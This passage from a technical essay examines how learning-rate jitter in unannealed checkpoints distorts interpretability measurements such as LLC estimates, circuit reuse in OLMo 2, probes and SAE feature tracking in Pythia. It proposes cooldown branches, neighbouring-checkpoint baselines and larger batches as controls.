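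The weights may also move into a region with a truly different LLC during cooldown, which is the change a researcher wants to detect. An increase in the estimate when the learning rate falls is therefore poor evidence that the model has become more complex.

Under the quadratic model, estimating the LLC twice, the second time with both $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ doubled, provides a check for any single checkpoint. The doubling leaves $s$ unchanged in every direction, so the correct part of the estimate stays the same while the displacement error doubles. The difference between the two estimates therefore equals the error in the first. In the 100-direction example with weak localization, the estimates would be 48.9 and 47.8, and adding the difference of 1.1 to the first gives back 50. The error from a downhill slope also doubles, so the difference includes it. The check becomes unreliable where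 the surface is far from quadratic, because a colder sampler explores a differently shaped region.

Even after a completed cooldown, a checkpoint may not be at an exact minimum of the loss used by the LLC estimator, because that loss leaves out AdamW's weight decay. Training settles where weight decay and the loss gradient balance, slightly above the minimum of the loss. The language model experiment used a weight decay of 0.05, and lowering the learning rate would not have removed this displacement.

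A direct test would estimate the LLC on the raw weights, an average of neighbouring checkpoints and an annealed copy, all from the same point in one run. Neither Hoogland and colleagues nor Furman and Lau made that comparison. If displacement is the main difference between the three, the gaps between their estimates should grow in proportion to $n\beta$ when $\gamma$ grows with it. A gap that stays constant while $n\beta$ changes would suggest a real difference in the loss surface around them.

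## Circuits, features and probes on unannealed weights

A negative LLC estimate shows that the estimator has failed, because the true LLC can't be negative. Most interpretability methods have no such check. They return plausible results for any set of weights, even when jitter has distorted those results.

To find a circuit, researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt: one that elicits the behaviour under study, and one that differs as little as possible but has a different correct answer. For each component of the network, they estimate how much the output would change if that component received its activation from the other version. The components with the largest estimated effects form the circuit. Weight noise shifts every estimate a little, which can move components near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

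A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many directions, called features, and reconstructs each of a model's activations from a few of them. One way to follow features through training is to train a separate SAE on every checkpoint and then match features across checkpoints. Jitter in the weights shifts the activations and SAE training adds its own randomness, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether two similar features are the same.

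A linear probe predicts something, such as the next token, from one layer's activations. Researchers train a new probe for each checkpoint, so it can adapt if jitter has only rotated or stretched the activations, but it cannot recover information that jitter has blurred.

### Why a measurement can be noisier than the loss

At a minimum the loss has no slope, so a small displacement $\delta$ raises it only in proportion to $\delta^2$. Other quantities have no reason to be flat at the same point. Take any number $M$ that a researcher computes from the weights, such as a component's score. Near the minimum $w^*$, with $H_M$ as the curvature matrix of $M$,

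$$M(w^*+\delta)\approx M(w^*)+\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_M\,\delta$$

The middle term makes $M$ fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint in proportion to the displacement, and hence to $\sqrt\eta$, but these fluctuations average to zero over many checkpoints. The last term adds a shift proportional to $\eta$ that remains after averaging. A tenfold lower learning rate therefore cuts the shift tenfold, but the fluctuations only by a factor of about 3.

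Two checkpoints with the same loss can have noticeably different activations, especially if their weights differ along a flat direction. In the worked example on jitter, a displacement of 0.71 along the flat direction raised the loss by only 0.0025. A direction can be flat because later layers compensate for the change, while the activations in between still shift.

Rankings and thresholds turn small fluctuations into visible changes. Suppose two components have true scores that differ by $d$, and jitter adds independent noise of standard deviation $s$ to each. If $d=s$, the weaker component ranks higher at about 24 per cent of checkpoints. If a lower learning rate shrinks the noise by a factor of 3.2, this falls to about 1.3 per cent.

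A checkpoint has one set of weights, so its displacement is the same for every prompt. Testing more prompts therefore does not average it out, and a confidence interval computed over prompts does not account for it.

### Circuits in OLMo 2

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, tracked circuits through the training of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model. Eight of their ten checkpoints came from the main pretraining stage of about 4 trillion tokens, and the other two came from the ends of separate anneals. Each anneal trained the model on about 51 billion more tokens with a falling learning rate.

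Their circuits consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. For each of 500 prompts per task, they kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of components as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains the components that appear in at least 95 per cent of these. They then computed reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

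$$\text{reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Reuse measures how similar the circuits for different prompts are within one checkpoint, so two checkpoints could have equal reuse but quite different circuits.

Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent depending on the task, and most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. The anneals then moved reuse in opposite directions on two tasks, CopyColors and indirect object identification (IOI). In CopyColors, the model retrieves a colour from the prompt to answer a multiple-choice question. In IOI, it completes a sentence with the right one of two names.

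| Task | Reuse, 399 billion tokens to the end of the main stage | Reuse after the anneals |
|---|---|---|
| CopyColors | 0 to 15% | 30 to 33% |
| IOI | 19 to 26% | 7% |

The model has 272 components, so each prompt's circuit has 27. Each component in the task's circuit therefore adds nearly 4 percentage points to reuse. The task's circuit shrank from 5–7 components to 2 on IOI, and grew from at most 4 to 8 or 9 on CopyColors. Both results are due to a few components crossing the 95 per cent threshold.

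The anneals also raised the model's accuracy from 2 to 37 per cent on addition, from 27 to 60 on the school science questions of ARC Easy, and from 38 to 98 on CopyColors. Li and Subramani think this is probably because the annealing data emphasized the kinds of text that such tests use. The learning rate and the data mixture changed together, so this comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

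The earlier checkpoints hint that the new data influenced reuse more than the lower learning rate did. If the model followed the 5-trillion-token cosine schedule that the OLMo 2 team planned, its learning rate had fallen by less than 2 per cent when reuse dropped most steeply, so a lower rate cannot explain that drop. On the same schedule, the rate fell to between a tenth and a fifth of its peak between 399 billion and 4 trillion tokens, while the data stayed the same. Reuse showed no clear change over that stretch and stayed within the ranges in the table. This evidence is weak, because the model was also learning then and the rate had not yet reached zero.

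They also tested whether each circuit mattered. They switched off the circuit and, separately, a random set of components of the same size and composition, then divided the difference in accuracy between the two by the intact model's accuracy. For IOI, with circuits of 30 per cent of all components, this necessity score was 50 to 70 per cent from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, and 9 to 13 per cent after the anneals. For most other tasks the score is hard to interpret before the anneals, because accuracy was already near chance and could not fall much. The random control is also unsteady in such a small model. On the annealed models, removing random components left CopyColors accuracy anywhere from 38 to 63 per cent.

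The choice of method can change a circuit more than one would expect from jitter. Li and Subramani compared two ways of scoring components on five finished models from other families. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 per cent of their combined components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. With the weights fixed, mean reuse also fell from 60.8 per cent to 38.5 per cent when they required a component to appear for every prompt instead of 85 per cent of them. A comparison of checkpoints is only meaningful if the scoring method and the threshold stay the same.

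Consensus circuits are even more fragile when built from finer units. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, median reuse was about 4 per cent even at a threshold of half the prompts, and effectively zero at 85 per cent. Reuse was only slightly higher for circuits of SAE features in one Gemma model. A researcher may prefer neuron circuits because they were much more specific to their task than component circuits, but a strict threshold leaves almost nothing to compare across checkpoints. The OLMo 2 analysis used only whole components.

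### Probes during a cooldown

Dremov and colleagues tried to find out which layers improve while the learning rate falls. Every 1,000 steps of a cooldown, they trained a linear probe on each hidden layer of their 210-million-parameter model to predict the next token. Each probe started from the model's output layer at that step and trained for 2,000 steps on a million tokens. They measured its perplexity on held-out text.

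Perplexity improved across the layers during the cooldown, with the largest relative gains in the last layers. Dremov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers refine their features more in this phase, but they describe the experiment as a first step that led to no useful conclusions about what changes inside the model.

Two reasons support their caution. First, a probe on the last layer starts from the model's output layer and does almost the same job, so its gain largely repeats the known fall in the model's loss. Second, noise removal should produce the same pattern as learning. The last layer's activations carry the effects of displaced weights in all 24 layers, while the first layer's carry only those of its own weights and the embedding's, so late layers should gain most even if a cooldown only shrank the jitter. Probing an average of the unannealed weights would help separate the two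 explanations, because averaging removes jitter without any new training.

### A floor under inactive parts

A constant learning rate does the most harm when a researcher wants to know which parts of a network are unused. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter from experimental quantum simulator data* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small network whose interpretation depends on knowing this. The network takes snapshots of atoms on a grid, with each atom measured in one of two states, and classifies each snapshot as coming from before or after a phase transition. Several parallel branches apply filters of different shapes to the grid, and each branch $k$ reduces its result to a single number $z_k$.

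During training they add a penalty to the loss:

$$\sum_k\lambda_k\,|z_k|$$

The weight $\lambda_k$ ranges from 0.001 for the smallest filter to 1,000 for the largest. A branch stays active only if it helps the classification enough to outweigh its penalty. On one dataset, only the branch that processes individual atoms stayed active, and the network classified solely by whether the average state of the atoms exceeded 0.387. On a second dataset, three branches stayed active.

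The output of an unused branch does not reach exactly zero, so Cybiński and colleagues count a branch as active if its output stays above an "optimization-induced floor". They found that scheduling the learning rate sharpened the difference between active and inactive branches.

A one-weight calculation shows why such a floor should exist and why it should depend on the learning rate. Let the only force on a weight $w$ be the penalty $\lambda|w|$. Its slope is $\lambda$ on one side of zero and $-\lambda$ on the other, however close to zero the weight is, so SGD always takes a step of size $\eta\lambda$. Once $w$ is closer to zero than that, every step overshoots. The weight then jumps back and forth across zero for ever, and its average distance from zero is

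$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}$$

At $\lambda=1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the distance is 0.005. A weight that the task needs but whose best value is 0.004 would look the same as an unused one. At a rate of 0.0001, the floor drops to 0.00005 and the two are easy to tell apart. With Adam's rescaling, the floor no longer depends on $\lambda$ but is still proportional to $\eta$. A branch combines many weights, so this calculation explains the mechanism but does not predict the floor in the real network.

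The clearest evidence that a high learning rate can hide sparse structure comes from one small network, where the researcher has to distinguish small values from zero. In a language model, the same concern applies to any count of near-zero weights or inactive components. Unused parts could be above a fixed threshold in the stable phase and below it after cooldown, so sparsity would seem to emerge when the rate falls. Scaling the threshold with the learning rate would partly correct for this. Units that can output exactly zero are less affected, as are SAEs that keep only a fixed number of active features.

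### Following features through Pythia

Noise at any step can affect the tracking of individual features across training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) tracked features in the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained a separate SAE for each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They used text that Pythia had not trained on, which avoids the recency bias of raw checkpoints.

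To match features, they ran both SAEs on the same 20,000 tokens and computed the correlation $r$ between the activations of every pair of features, one from each SAE. They used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, then kept the pairs with $r$ of at least 0.5. They counted unmatched features as born if they were in the later checkpoint and dead if they were in the earlier one.

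Features appeared and vanished about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. Stecher and colleagues also identified 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger that stayed matched in at least four of the last six checkpoints. They call these persistent carriers. In the smaller model, 73 per cent of its carriers were already present at step 1,000, compared with 59 per cent in the larger.

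Ignoring warmup, the learning rate on Pythia's cosine schedule was at 99 per cent of its peak at step 10,000, 84 per cent at step 40,000, 47 per cent at step 80,000, 16 per cent at step 120,000 and 10 per cent at the end. The early slowdown in births and deaths happened while the learning rate was near its peak, so annealing cannot explain it. Births then became about ten times rarer over the rest of training, and part of that decline could come from shrinking jitter.

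Noise makes features look less persistent than they are and inflates turnover. If a feature never changed, but noise made each comparison of checkpoints fail 10 per cent of the time, the feature would survive all five comparisons from step 1,000 to the end with a probability of 59 per cent. Otherwise, it would appear to die and a new feature would appear to be born. The carriers are therefore a safer finding than the turnover, because they stay matched despite the noise. However, features that fire on many tokens give steadier correlations than rare ones, which may account for some of their much better survival. When features in the smaller model were ranked by how spread out their firing was at step 1,000, 43 per cent of the top quarter survived, against 0.6 per cent of the bottom quarter.

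Stecher and colleagues also report that a carrier's firing pattern settles early, while its direction in activation space starts out almost unrelated to its final direction and approaches it over the rest of training. They interpret this as calibration, but a rising cosine with the final direction does not by itself show that the direction was heading anywhere in particular, because almost any path gets closer to its own endpoint. For example, a random walk in many dimensions that starts at zero, with step sizes proportional to Pythia's learning rate, has an expected cosine with its endpoint of about 0.41 at step 10,000, 0.79 at 40,000 and 0.96 at 80,000. The comparison is loose, because SAE directions are not weights of the model.

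This problem is less of a concern for their tests of importance, which use the final checkpoint, where the learning rate was lowest. Switching off all the carriers at once raised the smaller model's loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of less persistent features in comparable positions, though the 95 per cent intervals overlap. In the larger model the increases were 0.52 and 0.14, and the intervals are narrow and do not overlap. The intervals come from resampling the evaluation text, so they don't account for jitter in the weights.

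### A baseline from neighbouring checkpoints

Two checkpoints close together in training should have learned nearly the same things. If an analysis gives noticeably different results for them, the difference is a measure of noise, and a change between distant checkpoints is meaningful only if it is larger. Stecher and colleagues describe two robustness controls in their methods, a replication with an independent initialization and an SAE with a larger training budget. Neither compares neighbouring checkpoints, and the seven checkpoints in the main analysis are too far apart to measure this noise. Li and Subramani also report no comparison of neighbouring checkpoints for OLMo 2.

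In the smaller model, the loss caused by removing the carriers dipped at step 120,000, and Stecher and colleagues link the dip to a reorganization in the last layer they studied. Repeating the analysis at steps 119,000 and 121,000 would show whether the dip lasts longer than one checkpoint, and Pythia's closely spaced checkpoints would make this easy.

A useful baseline needs at least two measurements. Repeating the analysis on one checkpoint with new random seeds gives the noise of the method, and running it on neighbours gives the noise of the method and the weights together. If $D$ is the variance of the difference between neighbours, $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the method and $\sigma_w^2$ that of the weights, then

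$$D=2\,(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_w^2)$$

as long as the two checkpoints have independent jitter and learning between them is negligible. For example, if a probe's accuracy varies by 0.5 points across seeds, and the difference between neighbours has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the weights account for a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

The noise in neighbouring checkpoints is often correlated. In the quadratic model, the variance of the difference between two checkpoints $\Delta$ steps apart is about $2V(1-e^{-\eta h\Delta})$, where $V$ is the variance at one checkpoint. With $\eta=0.01$ and a gap of 1,000 steps, this variance reaches its full value of $2V$ in the stiff direction ($h=10$) but only about 10 per cent of that in the flat one ($h=0.01$). A baseline from a single close pair is therefore too low for any measure that depends on flat directions. Measuring the baseline at several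 gaps helps separate noise from learning, because noise levels off as the gap grows while steady learning keeps adding to the difference. In very flat directions, along which the weights are still wandering, the two remain hard to distinguish.

### Results that hold only at a critical point

Some theoretical results about learned features assume that training has converged, and a lower noise level is not enough to satisfy them. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, prove one for any weight matrix $W$ that multiplies a layer's activations. Let $a_i$ be the activations that enter the matrix for example $i$, $g_i$ the gradient of that example's loss with respect to them, and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. Angle brackets stand for the average over all training examples. At a critical point, where the gradient of the full training loss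 including weight decay is zero,

$$W^\top W=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\big\langle g_i\,a_i^\top\big\rangle$$

The left side of the equation shows which input directions the layer amplifies. The right side weights the activations by their influence on the loss, so the equation explains those learned directions in terms of the data.

The proof multiplies the gradient by $W^\top$ and sets the result to zero. If the gradient is not zero, rearranging the same lines gives the gap between the two sides:

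$$W^\top W-\text{(right side)}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,W^\top\nabla_W L_\lambda$$

where $L_\lambda$ is the loss with weight decay. Weight decay is usually small, so dividing by it magnifies whatever gradient remains. In their experiments, Boix-Adsera and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001, which magnifies the gradient 10,000-fold.

In the one-weight model, the equation fails by a wide margin. At a learning rate of 0.01, the typical displacement in the stiff direction is 0.023. For a weight of about 1, the left side of the equation is about 1, while the gap is typically about 2,300. Annealing to a tenth of the learning rate still leaves a gap of about 700. Averaging over many checkpoints leaves a gap of about $\eta\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, or 50 in this example, because the displacement enters both $W$ and the gradient. The exact numbers depend on the units of the toy model, but the small divisor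 comes from the theorem.

Their experiments support the equation under favourable conditions. They trained small image classifiers until the networks fitted the training data, and the two sides of the equation were highly correlated in every layer near the end of training. Gradient noise fades when a network fits every example, as in Furman and Lau's deep linear networks, but a language model never fits every example. Most language models also use AdamW, which applies weight decay outside the loss and rescales the gradient, so even a fully annealed model trained with it would not satisfy the equation exactly as stated.

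The theorem provides a simple test of convergence. The left side is symmetric by construction, but the right side is guaranteed to be symmetric only at a critical point. A researcher can therefore measure how asymmetric the right side is for a checkpoint before relying on any argument that assumes convergence.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also discuss two related formulas, the Neural Feature Ansatz and the equivariant ansatz. The Neural Feature Ansatz is an empirical pattern that others have found in several kinds of network, and the theorem offers an explanation of why it usually holds. The pattern may still hold on unannealed weights, but this explanation does not apply there. The equivariant ansatz comes from an analysis of SGD with noise, so it is a more natural candidate for stable-phase checkpoints. In their tests at convergence, it generally fitted less well than the theorem's equation.

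### Which measures are most exposed

The measures in the table are ordered by how much weight noise should affect them, from least to most. This order is inferred from the simple models, and the last column gives the available evidence.

| Measure | Effect of weight noise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Features that persist across distant checkpoints | Breaks matches, so it tends to understate persistence | Inferred |
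| Newly trained linear probes | Lowers accuracy, probably most in late layers | Dremov and colleagues measured gains during cooldown, but their cause is unknown |
| Circuits of heads and MLP blocks | Moves components near the threshold in or out | Inferred; in OLMo 2 the data changed along with the learning rate |
| Circuits of neurons or SAE features | Changes membership easily, since few units recur across prompts | Low reuse measured at fixed weights; the effect of jitter is inferred |
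| Births, deaths and directions of features | Inflates turnover and blurs directions | Inferred; no baseline from neighbouring checkpoints |
| Counts of inactive parts | Keeps unused parts above zero | Cybiński and colleagues found that scheduling the learning rate sharpens the difference |
| The convergence theorem, the LLC at a high $n\beta$ | Violates the assumption of a critical point | Follows from the mathematics |

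The Pythia work provides stronger evidence that some features form early and last than it does about how often the others are replaced. For circuits, the direct test is still missing. It would apply the same prompts, scoring method and threshold to a raw checkpoint, its close neighbours and a copy annealed on the same data.

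## Cooldown branches as snapshots

A cooldown branch can supply the annealed copy that the missing circuit comparison needs. It takes extra training but no new technique.

### The procedure

1. At step $k$, save the complete state of the run: the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the step count and the position in the data stream. Restarting the averages from zero cost Dremov and colleagues a little quality.
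2. Choose the data. To find out what the model has learned so far, use the batches that the main run will read next.
3. Choose the length. The usual choice is a fraction $c$ of the branch's total length, counted from step 0, so the branch ends at step $k/(1-c)$. Typical values of $c$ are 0.1 and 0.2.
4. Choose the shape of the cooldown and its final rate.
5. Train the branch, saving several checkpoints along the way, and store them apart from those of the main run.
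6. Analyse the last checkpoint, and record $k$, the length, the shape, the data and the final rate with every result.
7. Continue the main run from its own state. Nothing from the branch goes back into it.

In a WSD schedule, the planned length affects only the cooldown. If the cooldown takes up the last fraction $c$ of the run, changing the planned length to $k/(1-c)$ at step $k$ starts the cooldown immediately, and the branch follows the same schedule as a run planned for that length from the start. This is not true of a cosine run, because its learning rate has already fallen by step $k$.

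### Branches in scaling studies

Branches came into use for language models to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Fitting one requires finished models at many combinations of size and data, and with cosine schedules each combination needs its own run. Hu and colleagues trained six model sizes from 40 million to 2 billion parameters, one run each. They saved a checkpoint every 10 tokens per parameter, up to 60, and trained a copy of each further while lowering the learning rate.

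With their usual decay, a tenth as many tokens as the run before it, the six finished models of one size would take 81 tokens per parameter, 60 for the main run and 21 for the branches. Six separate runs would take 231. From their fit, they estimated that training uses computing power most efficiently at 192 tokens per parameter on average, compared with about 20 in the Chinchilla study. For the comparison with Llama 2, a family of models that Meta trained with cosine schedules, they had only published loss curves. The loss midway through a cosine run is higher than that of a model finished at that point, so they replaced that part of each curve with a straight line, a rough correction that branches would have made unnecessary.

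Hägele and colleagues compared branches with models trained from scratch, at sizes from 33 to 360 million parameters and three training lengths for each size. The branches, which had linear cooldowns of 20 per cent, reached almost exactly the same loss as separate cosine runs on the same number of tokens. This is the best evidence that a branch can substitute for a separately trained model.

They also estimated how much compute branches would have saved in the Chinchilla study. With four lengths per model and cooldowns of 10 per cent, the total falls from $5.59\times10^{23}$ to $2.36\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, which is 42 per cent of the original. Counting steps gives the same share.

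Some scaling questions can be answered without a cooldown. Hägele and colleagues cite two concurrent studies that found the best ratio of data to parameters from constant-rate runs alone. Without a cooldown, the models performed worse than they could have, so one was still necessary to estimate their achievable performance.

### Branches at epochs 4, 8, 16 and 32

In a recent example from astronomy, *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (Sartor and Mentasti, 2026) trained networks of about 133 million parameters to analyse simulated data from LISA, a planned space-based gravitational-wave detector. The networks estimate a range of plausible values for each property of pairs of stars whose signals overlap.

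The simulator produces new data at every step, so an epoch here means one sixty-fourth of a run, or between 22,000 and 50,000 steps. The learning rate was constant after a warmup and fell to zero over the last 20 per cent of the run. Every four epochs the program saved the run's whole state, including the random-number generator's key, so that a resumed run draws the same data as an uninterrupted one. Sartor and Mentasti then started branches from epochs 4, 8, 16 and 32 with $c=0.2$. These ended at epochs 5, 10, 20 and 40.

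Sartor and Mentasti did this for six versions of the problem, which differ in the frequency range and the number of overlapping sources. With one exception, each longer branch had a lower loss on held-out data than the shorter one before it. In three of the five versions where the main run finished, the branch that ended at epoch 40 had a lower loss than the finished 64-epoch model. They warn that they trained each version only once, and that differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

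In the sixth version, the main run diverged at epoch 51, just before its cooldown, so all its checkpoints were unannealed. Its best held-out loss, a negative log-likelihood that can fall below zero, was −1.053 at epoch 43. The branch from epoch 8 had reached −1.135 by epoch 10, and the branch from epoch 32 reached −1.200. Comparing the main run's raw checkpoints with the epoch 8 branch would have wrongly suggested that more than 30 further epochs of training brought no improvement. For the loudest sources, the unannealed model's range of plausible frequencies was 17 times as wide as the range from a slow conventional method, compared with 9.7 times for the branch from epoch 32.

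### What branches cost

A branch from step $k$ adds

$$\frac{k}{1-c}-k=\frac{ck}{1-c}$$

steps of training. At $c=0.2$ that is a quarter of $k$. The four branches of Sartor and Mentasti took 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, or 15 in all. That is 23 per cent of their 64-epoch run, but it would be 47 per cent of a run that stopped at epoch 32. The table gives the cost of several designs as a share of the main run up to the last branching point.

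| Branching points | Cooldown | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Four, each at twice the step of the one before | 20% of each branch's total length | 47% |
| Ten, evenly spaced | 20% of each branch's total length | 138% |
| Ten, evenly spaced | 10% of each branch's total length | 61% |
| Ten, evenly spaced | Fixed, 2% of the main run | 20% |

Doubling the gap between branches each time limits the total compute, because each branch uses twice as much as the one before, so all the earlier branches together use less than the last. At $c=0.2$, the total stays below half the compute of the main run, however many branches there are. But doubling leaves few snapshots late in training.

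### Fixed-length cooldowns

The cooldown may not have to grow with the run, and if it doesn't, late branches don't take much compute. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a formula to the loss curves of many runs and used it to predict the best share of training to spend on cooldown. For a model of 1 billion parameters, the best share fell from about 35 per cent of a 30,000-step run to 11 per cent at 100,000 steps and 4 per cent at 300,000. The length of the cooldown stayed nearly constant, at about 10,400, 11,200 and 11,800 steps by their formula. This agrees with the longest run of Hägele and colleagues, for which a 10,000-step cooldown was nearly enough.

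In the quadratic model, the reason is that the time jitter takes to decay depends on the learning rate and the curvature but not on the length of the run. The evidence is still thin, because the formula for run length is based on three run lengths and the best shares are predictions from fitted curves.

The best share also stayed the same across model sizes and on held-out data, so a team could tune the cooldown on a small model. It depended, however, on the peak learning rate. In fits by Wang and colleagues, doubling that rate makes the best cooldown about 1.6 times as long for ordinary dense models and about twice as long for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Tuning the cooldown precisely may not help much, since Schaipp and colleagues found only small benefits from adapting its length when they stretched a schedule to between 1.5 and 4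 times its original length.

Snapshots from different steps are easier to compare when their cooldowns are the same length. In the LISA example, the cooldown from epoch 32 was eight times as long as the one from epoch 4, so some of the difference between their results comes from the cooldowns. Ten cooldowns of 11,000 steps each would add 37 per cent to a 300,000-step run.

Much shorter branches remove only part of the jitter. In the quadratic model, a linear cooldown of $D$ steps that starts at rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement inherited from the checkpoint by $e^{-\eta hD/2}$. The table shows this factor at $\eta=0.01$.

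| Length of the cooldown | Curvature $h=1$ | $h=0.1$ | $h=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 8% | 78% | 98% |
| 2,000 steps | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 steps | Under 0.01% | 0.7% | 61% |

A 500-step branch removes the displacement along stiff directions, which may be enough for a better estimate of the loss. It would do little to improve an estimate of a single feature's direction if that depends on flat directions. Even after 10,000 steps, most of the displacement in the flattest column remains, so two branches from neighbouring checkpoints can still differ noticeably along flat directions.

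### How far to lower the rate

The final learning rate is a separate choice, and lower isn't always better. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open 70-billion-parameter model that the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained on about 12 trillion tokens. The team had planned a cosine decay to zero, but the training loss and the size of the weights stopped changing when the learning rate dropped below 1 per cent of its peak. The team then set a floor of $1.5\times10^{-6}$, 1 per cent of the peak, for the rest of pretraining.

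Simple arithmetic explains much of this. A cosine schedule that ends at zero is below 1 per cent of its peak for the last 6.4 per cent of steps, which in this run would have been about 80,000 steps. Together, those steps add up to only about 270 steps at the full rate. Holding the rate at the floor gives 800, which is still tiny, so the extra distance the weights can move may not be enough to explain why the floor helped. The K2 Team also warns that small learning rates can interact badly with numerical precision. An update smaller than the gap between adjacent numbers the computer can store leaves the weight unchanged.

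Other cooldown shapes mostly avoid the problem. A linear cooldown to zero falls below 1 per cent of the stable rate only in its last 1 per cent of steps, and a square-root cooldown only in its last 2 per cent. A branch could also stop at 1 per cent of the stable rate. In the quadratic model, that leaves about 1 per cent of the excess loss in the directions that have had time to settle.

Lowering the learning rate only to the usual floor of 10 per cent gives a measurably higher loss than lowering it to zero. In the K2 Team's pilot runs with a 257-million-parameter model, the validation loss was 2.815 for a cosine to zero, 2.817 for a straight line to zero and 2.845 for a cosine to 10 per cent. Benchmark scores may not follow the same pattern. Hägele and colleagues trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and its average score was 45.88 with a cosine to zero and 46.26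 with a cosine to 10 per cent. They suspect that the model saturates too early when the rate goes to zero. The gap is small and could also be chance, but a branch meant to predict benchmark scores should end at the rate that the finished model will use.

### What else changes, and how to control for it

A branch trains on more data than the checkpoint it came from, 25 per cent more at $c=0.2$. The natural control is a branch of equal length at a constant rate. A WSD run already includes one, because the main run passes through step $k/(1-c)$ at its full rate. If the main run and the branch read the same batches, the main run's change between steps $k$ and $k/(1-c)$ shows the effect of more training, and the difference between the two at the later step shows the effect of the lower rate. Because the main run's checkpoint includes jitter, several checkpoints from around that step make a better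 control than one.

It is also hard to match a branch to a point in the main run. In the river valley picture, a cooldown with the square-root shape moves the model only a third as far as the same number of steps at the full rate. The branch from epoch 32 in the LISA example had trained on 40 epochs of data, but by this measure it had only got as far as the main run at about epoch 35. The main run might reach an ability found in the branch anywhere in that interval or later. A shorter branch narrows the interval.

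The data used during a cooldown can matter more than the cooldown itself. Hu and colleagues decayed the learning rate twice from the same stable-phase checkpoint of their 2.4-billion-parameter model, once on pretraining data alone and once with high-quality text and instruction examples mixed in. They then fine-tuned both copies in the same way on 4 billion tokens. The copy decayed on mixed data scored 42.3 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 52.6 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, while the other scored 27.7 and 40.0. For their 1.2-billion-parameter model, doubling the amount of fine-tuning barely changed the C-Eval score, so the fine-tuning data could not make up for data left out of the decay. A branch used to study what the main run has learned must therefore keep the main run's data mixture.

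Lowering the rate also lets the weights move into a sharper region, and no choice of data prevents this. Analysing several points along the branch helps to show whether a result depends on that sharper region. If a circuit is the same at half the stable rate, at a tenth and at the end, the sharper region at the end can't have produced it. If the circuit appears only in the last stretch, the result applies to the annealed model and may never hold for the main run. Different measurements can also change at different times. In the experiments of Hägele and colleagues, some benchmarks rose as soon as the cooldown began, while others didn't.

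The cooldown's shape and the order of the data affect the result through the bias and variance that Dremov and colleagues measured. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), summarizing such work, also links sharper decays to sharper minima and gentler decays to flatter ones. If that holds, two branches from one checkpoint could give different curvature measurements only because their cooldown shapes differ. Running a second cooldown shape from the same checkpoint tests for this.

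Running two or three branches with differently shuffled batches shows how much a result varies with data order. But the branches all inherit the displacement of the same starting checkpoint, so their agreement can be misleading. Starting one of them from a checkpoint a few thousand steps earlier or later is a stronger test and takes the same amount of compute.

### Raising the batch size instead

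A larger batch also reduces gradient noise, so a branch could raise the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate. When Hu and colleagues doubled the batch for their 1.2-billion-parameter model from 2 to 4 million tokens, the loss dropped. They suggest that the larger batch has an effect similar to a lower learning rate.

A large-batch branch is useful for analysis because it removes noise without raising the stability limit of $2/\eta$, so the very sharp regions that a cooldown allows stay out of reach. Sharpness could still rise towards the limit as the noise falls. If a finding appears in both a large-batch branch and an ordinary cooldown, it probably comes from noise removal. If it appears only in the cooldown, the sharper region may be the cause.

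The disadvantage of a larger batch is that each step uses more data. By the rough argument for Adam in an earlier section, the excess loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. A batch 16 times as large removes about three quarters of it, but 1,000 such steps use as much data as 16,000 ordinary ones. Reducing the excess loss to a tenth would take a batch 100 times as large.

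A larger batch also helps only while batch noise keeps the loss high. Wang and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter model with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. At the same step, the standard deviation of the three losses was only about 0.008. Hu and colleagues, however, saw a visible drop in loss when they doubled a batch about as large as the smallest of these. The results are easier to reconcile if the useful batch size changes during training, and both groups found that it grows as the loss falls.

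### Which model does a branch represent?

A cooldown branch is a good approximation of the model its developer would get by stopping now, provided that the branch follows the developer's own recipe. The recipe includes the planned length, shape and final learning rate of the cooldown, as well as the data, which for OLMo 2 included a new mixture in the final stage. If users will get a fine-tuned model, the branch needs the same fine-tuning before a safety test on it means much.

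The same branch can mislead researchers about the main run. The main run never has the branch's weights, and the branch is likely to forget more in fine-tuning than the raw checkpoint does. A researcher whose evidence comes from a branch should report that a circuit forms in models annealed from step $k$, rather than that it "forms at step $k$."

A healthy branch also doesn't show that the main run is healthy. In the LISA run that diverged, the branch from epoch 32 finished training and had the lowest loss of the four. The main run stayed at the high learning rate, and 19 epochs later its loss was no longer finite.

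## How averaging imitates a lower learning rate

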